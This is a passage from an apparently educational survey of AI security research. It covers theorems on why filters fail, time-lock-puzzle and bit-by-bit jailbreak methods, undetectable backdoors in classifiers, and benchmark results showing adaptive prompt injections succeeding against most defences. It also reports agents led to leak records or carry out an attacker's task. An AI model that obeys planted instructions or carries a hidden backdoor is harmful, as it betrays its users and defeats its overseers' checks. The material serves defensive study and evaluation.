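The logic is valid, but the rule is extreme because it makes a filter block anything that could conceivably be a coded message, even when the chance is negligible. Few owners would want such a filter. Also, anyone who can write a code that turns one particular $F$ into a remark about the weather must already have $F$. An attacker who doesn't know $F$ in advance needs a general-purpose cipher, which typically produces gibberish that a filter can block.

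Glukhov and colleagues also describe a slower attack that avoids this problem. If the filter allows just two different outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the user can ask for the forbidden text one binary digit at a time, each in a separate conversation. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight binary digits per character, would take 8,000 requests. In principle, the attack works against any filter that judges each output separately, as long as nothing blocks the requests. A cap on the number of requests would make it impractical in many cases.

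A more realistic version is the mosaic prompt, in which a user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits who can do it. The strict "everything or nothing" result does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together, but mosaic prompts can still get past it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control what users and untrusted text can reach, as well as try to recognise bad content.

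### Filters weaker than the model

Filters that check prompts before the model reads them are usually small language models, because a large one would add cost and delay. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that using a smaller filter can leave the model open to attack. The team includes the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum. An earlier version of the paper appeared in July 2025 as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

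The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. In the original 1996 design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. Every step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed it up. The sender can make a puzzle quickly because they know the large number's prime factors and can use them as a shortcut.

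An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits, and uses those digits to choose the wording of a harmless-looking prompt. If there are 1,024 natural ways to phrase a question about gardening, picking one conveys ten binary digits, so a prompt with enough of these choices can convey the whole puzzle. A reader sees only ordinary questions about gardening. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that is much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in the time it runs. It can't even distinguish the prompt from a genuine question, because that would require distinguishing the puzzle from random digits.

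The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. For each such source, there is a language model, and a quick way of making harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter must let harmless prompts through with high probability, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography.

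The model in the theorem is specially built to decode wording and solve puzzles, and Ball and colleagues don't claim that commercial chatbots do this. They reply that an outside body that can't see inside a model needs a filter that works for all models, and that one counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. This is a good answer for a regulator vetting models it knows nothing about, but a weaker one for a company filtering its own model, which it can inspect. The theorem also wouldn't apply if the company paid to run a filter as powerful as the model.

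Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it covers only harm that nobody can recognise in a reasonable time, such as a complicated business plan that turns out years later to have shut out certain customers. When harm is easy to recognise, the theorem doesn't apply and a filter is easy to build. For example, a company can block answers that contain credit card numbers.

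Their experiments suggest that the imbalance between filters and models matters in practice. They ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts past two small filters. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 88% when they were written in a simple cipher. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%. For an attack to succeed, the main model must also decode the prompt and comply. The team reports only two examples of this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading model with its safety training intact.

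### Backdoors that testing can't find

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's developer is honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest one. A bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants instructions for changing a few digits of their applications so that the bank will approve them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues ask whether the bank could discover the scheme before using the classifier.

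A digital signature can hide the backdoor. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats some unimportant digits of each application as a possible signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor.

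Valid signatures are so rare among possible applications that the bank could test the classifier for years without finding one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no feasible procedure can find an input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ. The method works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

A bank that could examine the classifier's internals might notice the signature check. For a simpler kind of model, Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. These models have a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. The company can run exactly the algorithm the bank asked for, on the right data, and tamper only with the random number generator, so that it draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them from truly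 random numbers would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which cryptographers have based codes meant to withstand quantum computers.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a finished model by inspecting it. Suppose someone invents a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers. The proof implies that a dishonest trainer could make a version that no efficient inspection can tell apart from the honest one, but in which every input has a near neighbour that the classifier gets wrong. Any efficient inspection must therefore either pass some backdoored models or fail some honest ones.

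Researchers have proved the strongest form of hiding only for networks with one hidden layer, and don't know whether it extends to modern deep networks. More importantly, a buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the training correctly, although this takes a lot of computation and doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. The bank could also add random noise to each application several times and average the answers, which cancels any backdoor that depends on changes much smaller than the noise. But a company that knew the noise level could design a backdoor to survive it. Training the network further is less promising, because the company can rewrite any network so that the standard training procedure leaves it unchanged.

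### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

NIST announced in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The theorem behind the announcement has the most official backing of any impossibility result, but its proof in the preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), doesn't support NIST's conclusion. Vassilev (2026) published the journal version in May.

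It is based on Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which deals with the length of computer programs. A short program can print "ab" a million times, but most strings of a million characters have no pattern, so the shortest program that prints one is about as long as the string itself. Chaitin showed that a fixed system of proof can't establish that the shortest program for any particular string is longer than a certain limit.

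Vassilev applies this to a policy that forbids some prompts, and to a "checker" that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement that it can never verify. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$, the statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". The argument goes as follows:

1. There are finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since an attacker can always pad one with harmless text. So the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
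2. Imagine a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs a program longer than $n$, and then prints that prompt.
3. This search program is short, because the only part that depends on $n$ is the number itself. If $n$ is a million bits, writing it down takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
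4. So if the checker ever accepted such a proof, a program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts one.

Up to this point the argument is essentially Chaitin's, and it works. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. Nobody can verify how long a program has to be to print the prompt, but a filter doesn't need that information. The recruiter's filter can block a CV that contains hidden instructions without any information about the shortest program that would print the CV.

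The preprint mentions a more relevant statement, that $x$ is a prompt the policy forbids, but the proof isn't about that statement. The proof assumes that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, because the search program has to go through them one by one. A filter could use the same method to block them all. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy deems unacceptable "and blocks", so by definition none of them gets through.

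A filter that refuses every prompt shows the gap. It is a finite set of guardrails with one rule. Chaitin's limit still applies, so some truths about its forbidden prompts cannot be verified by any checker, but no harmful prompt gets past it. The filter is useless, but the proof does not require the system to be useful. A recruitment form made only of tick boxes is a less drastic example, since it blocks all hidden text and still does part of its job.

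Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a filter could in principle stop every forbidden prompt by checking against a complete list. That list would be far too long for any computer to hold. This is a strong reason to expect practical filters to miss some forbidden prompts, but it concerns computing resources rather than the limits of proof.

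This part of the proof has another flaw. According to the theorem, there is a *true* statement that the checker can't verify. But in one case in the proof, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, which makes the statement about program length false. The preprint counts this case as a success for the theorem because the checker won't verify the statement, even though a correct checker shouldn't verify a false statement.

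To repair the argument, someone would have to show that any filter allowing enough harmless prompts must also allow a harmful one. Ball and colleagues prove roughly this, but their proof needs assumptions from cryptography, a limit on the filter's speed and a specially built model. Nobody appears to have published a reply disputing Vassilev's proof. The long record of broken guardrails is enough to justify NIST's advice to keep searching for weaknesses, whether or not Vassilev's proof is valid.

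### Where the errors fall

A related theorem leads to a more hopeful conclusion. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads the code and decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and approves a program only with evidence that a machine can check. The only requirement is that a program never perform a specific forbidden action.

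Consider a program that performs the forbidden action if the rulebook certifies it, and otherwise does nothing. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one. The program therefore does nothing, which makes it safe but uncertified. Every reliable rulebook has such a program, about as long as the rulebook itself.

This limit makes the gatekeeper less useful but not less secure, because it rejects some safe programs but never admits an unsafe one. Linux already uses a verifier of this kind for small programs that run inside its core, and programmers put up with it rejecting some safe ones. Incompleteness doesn't by itself mean that attacks get through, because the designer can often choose which kind of error to accept.

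If every program must stop within a set number of steps, the gatekeeper can check it by running it in isolation for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Such programs rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can write one on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps missed none of the unsafe ones that Pérez-Acle could identify.

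Together, the theorems give good reason to doubt that a filter using little computation can protect every model without access to its internals. They also give good reason to reject assurances based only on how a model behaves in tests, at least when the buyer has grounds to distrust whoever trained it. For example, a bank that bought a classifier from a dishonest supplier couldn't establish that it was safe by testing it for another year.

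Guarantees are still possible against a restricted attacker. For example, a certificate can guarantee that an image's label won't change if no pixel changes by more than a stated amount. Guarantees about what the surrounding software allows are also possible. If the recruiter's tool has no access to email, no hidden text in a CV can make it send one. Even if it has access, ordinary software can intercept every message it tries to send and block those to addresses outside the company. Software can't enforce "Score this CV fairly" in the same way, because unfair scoring isn't an event it can recognise.

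## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail against attackers who adapt?

The theorems do not rule out defences that work well in practice, so developers have to test whether a particular defence does. The easy way is to collect known attacks, run them against the defended system and count the successes. If 5 out of 500 get through, the attack success rate is 1%, but only for those 500 attacks.

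A fixed test like this can expose a weak defence, but it leaves out adaptive attackers, who know the defence and keep trying. The test of the recruiter's phrase filter left them out too. The problem is worse when developers build the defence from the same well-known attacks used to test it, because it may then stop few others.

### How image defences failed in 2018

To attack an image classifier, researchers usually calculate its gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, the weights show which way to change each pixel. For a deep network, the attacker recalculates the gradient after each small change and keeps changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss most.

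A defence can disrupt this calculation without making the classifier more robust. Suppose it rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Rounding usually erases a tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to push each pixel. But changing every pixel by 0.02 pushes about a fifth of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the total shift in the score is still about 2. An attacker can get past the defence by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

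*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' inventors claimed that they withstood white-box attacks, but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the three researchers developed ways to bypass them. Rounding is one way to obfuscate a gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two others: adding randomness, and passing the image through the network so many times that the gradient explodes or vanishes.

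A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, that is a strong indication of obfuscated gradients, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). Researchers began to use a checklist of five signs of obfuscation, and took passing it as proof that a defence was sound. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still owe its results to obfuscation.

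### Why testing got worse with language models

Testers of image defences could use algorithms that needed little computing power and found attacks far better than people could. Text is harder to search because it can't be changed by a tiny amount. One standard gradient method makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise just 20 tokens, and experts working by trial and error routinely do better.

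Many researchers therefore went back to testing against fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or ran general-purpose attack software without adjusting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judged that adaptive testing of language-model defences was worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

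### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text to set it apart from the instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its inventors optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
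- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text. MELON runs the agent again on a dummy task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work on each defence. In the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed an attempt, tested it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model learned from its successes and failures over 32 sessions of five attempts per example. The team used a gradient attack only on the defence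 RPO. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked all the attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes raised their scores without succeeding.

Most of the tests against prompt injection used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, calendars and other office tools. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. The attack figures show the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached their goal. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

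| Added defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other defences did no better. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign, which had let through 2% of fixed attacks. Reinforcement learning broke RPO in 98% of cases and both Circuit Breakers and StruQ in 100%. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

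Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which allowed only 5% of the same attacks by itself. The search attack was less successful against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where it succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 75% with neither. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

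The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence. A developer who relied on that test couldn't have told which defences helped.

Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little to stop them, because the injected text appears to serve that request. Filters have trouble detecting the text because it looks like an ordinary office notice, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also flag many real notices. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

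People were better attackers than software. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the software. Among those who tried all 29, the best individual succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their design would block the attack in most of the chosen scenarios. The results don't cover every kind of defence, but they show that four common approaches failed against attackers with modest budgets, and that the original tests gave almost no sign of this weakness.

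### Does adapting make the difference?

An adaptive attack may succeed because it takes account of the defence, or simply because it is a better attack. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that helps to separate these explanations. It tested eight defences on 100 cases, half involving direct harm, such as unauthorised payments, and half the theft of personal data. The agents used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and used an algorithm to find a string of text that made the injected instruction more effective.

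Without a defence, the original injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most of the defences reduced these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Adaptive attacks then raised the success rate above 50% for every defence on both agents.

One of the eight defences was a filter that blocks improbable sequences of words, which often catches the gibberish that such algorithms produce. When Zhan and colleagues optimised the strings without accounting for the filter, the attack succeeded in 24% of cases against Vicuna and 22% against Llama. When they adapted the attack to the filter by using a method that produces more natural text, the rates rose to 76% and 61%.

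The study was limited to small models and didn't test combinations of defences, which the team expected to be stronger. Later researchers have found this kind of optimisation less effective against larger and newer models.

### Public competitions

Competitions show that large groups of people can find successful attacks without access to a model's internals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. One goal was to get an agent to reveal another patient's medical records. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 succeeded.

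That is about 3.4% of attempts, but every model failed at least once on every type of misbehaviour tested. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 attempts. Although the list of attacks was fixed, the test was informative because the models failed, and developers would have learned much less from a pass.

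Gray Swan later made the task harder by also requiring attackers to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

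*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these were reused attacks that people had developed against other models, so the result is weaker evidence of how the new models would fare against someone attacking them directly.

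### Pop-ups that fool web agents

Attackers can also target web agents through what appears on the screen. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), using pop-ups that looked harmless, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a malicious download, but the screenshot didn't show its destination. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes to make 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents work from screenshots alone, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

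The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights or code. A language model could revise the pop-up's wording and some of the page's appearance, with at most 10 attempts per page. The team then ran each final page three times and counted how often the agent completed the harmful action. The average success rate for the attacks was 91.87% across 10 defences for computer-use agents and 91.99% across 11 defences for browser-use agents.

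Adaptation explains only part of this. Before the attacker changed anything, the same pages succeeded 78% and 81% of the time on average, because most of the defences did almost nothing against them. One detector, WARD-2B, had blocked every attack in an older set whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. The new pop-ups, also a fixed set, beat it about 90% of the time without any tuning.

Adaptation mattered most for the few defences that had worked. With SnapGuard, which checks screenshots, only 15.9% of attacks on browser-use agents succeeded when the pages were fixed, but 80.6% succeeded when the attacker adapted them. SnapGuard had mostly been detecting the pages' visual simplicity, which the attacker could change.

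The team also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped all the attacks but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents, up from about 1%. They compared it with the old version on the fixed set of pages, so the result doesn't show how it would perform if the attacker adapted again. All the main tests used one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the agent, and larger models may be harder to fool.

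### Are these tests unfair to the defender?

A developer could reply that real attackers don't know how the defence works and don't get hundreds of attempts. The first objection is reasonable for attacks like those of Zhan and colleagues, since most commercial agents use models whose internals are secret. But security engineers have long assumed that attackers know a system's design, a principle that dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography. Designs leak, and many developers publish theirs.

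Attackers also succeed with much less knowledge. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence and 95% with full information. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections using only the defended system's outputs. They tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks and found none that both kept the system useful and withstood the attack.

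The number of attempts is often modest too. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. GPT-5 Mini took more queries, with medians of 38 to 110. These figures exclude scenarios the attacker never broke, so they understate the average effort.

The objection is stronger on feedback. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, whereas someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may never learn what happened. A company can also limit attempts or close suspicious accounts. But attackers can often practise on their own copy of a product, or on a different model. Pages that had fooled Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other models between 84% and 95% of the time on average, without further tuning.

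Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results are strong evidence against claims of complete protection. But a 95% success rate after hundreds of queries doesn't mean the next malicious email has a 95% chance of working. In one part of their competition, only 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, although the search attack eventually broke 47% of the scenarios. Both figures are useful, but the first matters more to a company that can limit attempts. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

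### Defences reported to hold up

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has some of the strongest published results of any defence. It asks an ordinary language model to find and delete any injected instructions before the agent reads the text. On 629 AgentDojo scenarios, fixed attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time with no defence and less than 1% of the time with PromptArmor using GPT-4o or a newer model. PromptArmor wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean text, and the agent completed more of its tasks under attack with PromptArmor than without it.

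Shi and colleagues also tested it with AgentVigil, an automated tool that rewrites attacks according to how well they work. They ran the tool against the defended agent and kept the five best attack templates, which succeeded in only 0.34% of cases.

This is better than using only a fixed list, but the attacks the tool developed against PromptArmor were weak. Even with PromptArmor switched off, they succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the fixed attacks and 70.5% for those the tool developed against an undefended agent. One explanation is that attackers have to weaken their instructions to hide them from PromptArmor. Another is that the tool learned almost nothing because nearly all its attempts failed.

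Yin and colleagues encountered this second problem. When a strong defence blocked almost everything, an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning kept repeating a few ideas and almost never succeeded. After they changed the training to encourage variety and learn more from rare successes, the attacker steadily improved against the same defence. An attack can therefore fail because its search method is poor. Nasr and colleagues cite PromptArmor's evaluation as one that used a general-purpose attack without tailoring it to the defence, though PromptArmor wasn't among the 12 defences they attacked. PromptArmor's low figures are promising, but Shi and colleagues' tests don't justify calling it robust.

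Combined defences can look stronger than they are for a similar reason. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested detectors from his own open-source project. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he adapted them to evade it. In another test, he adapted 20 attacks to evade a different detector. It missed them all, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. However, he had not adapted those attacks to the full set, and 20 is a small sample.

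Some narrower defences have better evidence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user received it. It let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks. This check is easier than recognising manipulation in general, because the developer knows exactly which secrets must not appear.

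The attacker's strength matters even for the best models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built teams of AI agents that share notes and successful ideas while searching for injections. They tested these teams in 100 simulated scenarios against four versions of Gemini and several models with public weights. The teams could still reliably get models, including some that had looked robust in Gray Swan's competition, to follow planted instructions. Every model became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, so a low attack success rate can go out of date even if the defence stays the same.

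The researchers switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results don't apply directly to Google's finished products. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, such as getting an agent to record someone's vital signs when its task was to book a tutor. This tests whether a model can ignore a stranger's instructions when it has no other reason to refuse. A model might still refuse a harmful instruction that reached it the same way, although Kurakin and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into something harmful.

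## How far can training make a model resist attack?

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that fool the model, train it to give the right answer to those inputs, then repeat the process on the improved model. This has made image classifiers and language models much harder to fool, but it hasn't made any of them foolproof, even under the narrow threat models that researchers use in tests.

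### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written together as $\theta$, to make the average loss on $N$ training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same with the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the developer's is to find weights that keep the loss low anyway. For an image classifier, each round of training goes as follows:

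1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Use the gradient to change the pixels in small steps that raise the loss. If a pixel goes past the permitted limit, move it back to the limit.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

If the search takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computing as usual, because each step takes about as much as an ordinary update. A model trained with a weak search may learn to withstand only weak attacks.

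The linear classifier of 3s and 7s shows why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose each of its 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than a midpoint in 7s and 0.01 darker in 3s, with random variation of 0.2. One pixel is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.002, so a classifier that uses them all is almost never wrong. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a 7 by 0.02 moves the average from 0.01 above the midpoint to 0.01 below it, so the classifier is almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to ignore these small differences in brightness and rely on a few strong clues, such as the crossbar of the 7, which may be right only 95% of the time. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made this argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

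RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, shows how large the cost is in practice. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The paper behind the ranking, *RobustBench*, describes its standard test as a combination of white-box and black-box attacks. These were some of the results in April 2026:

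| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust on the list (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Most accurate on ordinary images (2024) | 95.23% | 68.06% |

In 2018, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost eight percentage points. The most robust classifier now loses only about one point, partly because its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. But it still gets about a quarter of the photographs wrong under attack. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the highest accuracy under attack listed by RobustBench is 42.66%, for a classifier with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images.

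These figures are more reliable than most because the ranking uses the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model. One classifier scored 75.28% on the standard test, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% against an attack tailored to its design.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the most robust classifier, estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some of the attacks change a small photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the gap therefore comes from the test, but most of the difference between the classifier's 74% and 90% is a real weakness.

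### A guarantee made from noise

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to known attacks but doesn't prove anything about unknown ones. Randomized smoothing does come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its simplest and best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The software labels an image by making many copies, adding fresh random noise to every pixel of each, and running them all through an ordinary classifier. It then picks the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "7", and $p$ is more than half. To change the final label, an attacker has to reduce that share to half or less.

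The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. If the attacker changes the image by a distance $r$, the whole cloud moves by $r$. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that the share of 7s falls fastest when the boundary between "7" and the other answers is flat and at right angles to the attack. A guarantee for that case therefore covers every possible classifier. With a flat boundary, only the noise in the direction of the attack matters, and it follows a simple bell curve. If the boundary is at a distance $d$ from the original image, then

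$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. After the attack, the boundary is only $d - r$ away, so the share falls to $\Phi((d-r)/\sigma)$. This is still more than a half as long as $r$ is less than $d$. Solving the equation for $d$ gives the distance within which no attack can change the answer:

$$\text{radius} = \sigma \times \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

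With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In a black-and-white image with 10,000 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 0.012 to every pixel, or three brightness steps. It also covers turning one black pixel white, a distance of 1, but not two, a distance of 1.41. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier attack that changed every pixel by 0.02, a distance of 2, or a sticker that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, a distance of 5.

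A larger radius needs a larger $p$ or more noise, and both have limits. Nobody can measure $p$ exactly, but if the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9 and requires running the classifier 100,000 times for one image. More noise makes the image harder to recognise, and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 is already half the full range from black to white. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet image, shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness step.

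The proof doesn't extend to changes in the meaning of text, because no simple measure of distance captures them. Adding "not" to a candidate's reference can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. Researchers can certify that a text classifier will give the same answer if an attacker replaces a few words. But someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page may have written the whole page, so it isn't realistic to assume that an attacker can change only a few words.

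### Marking text and ranking instructions

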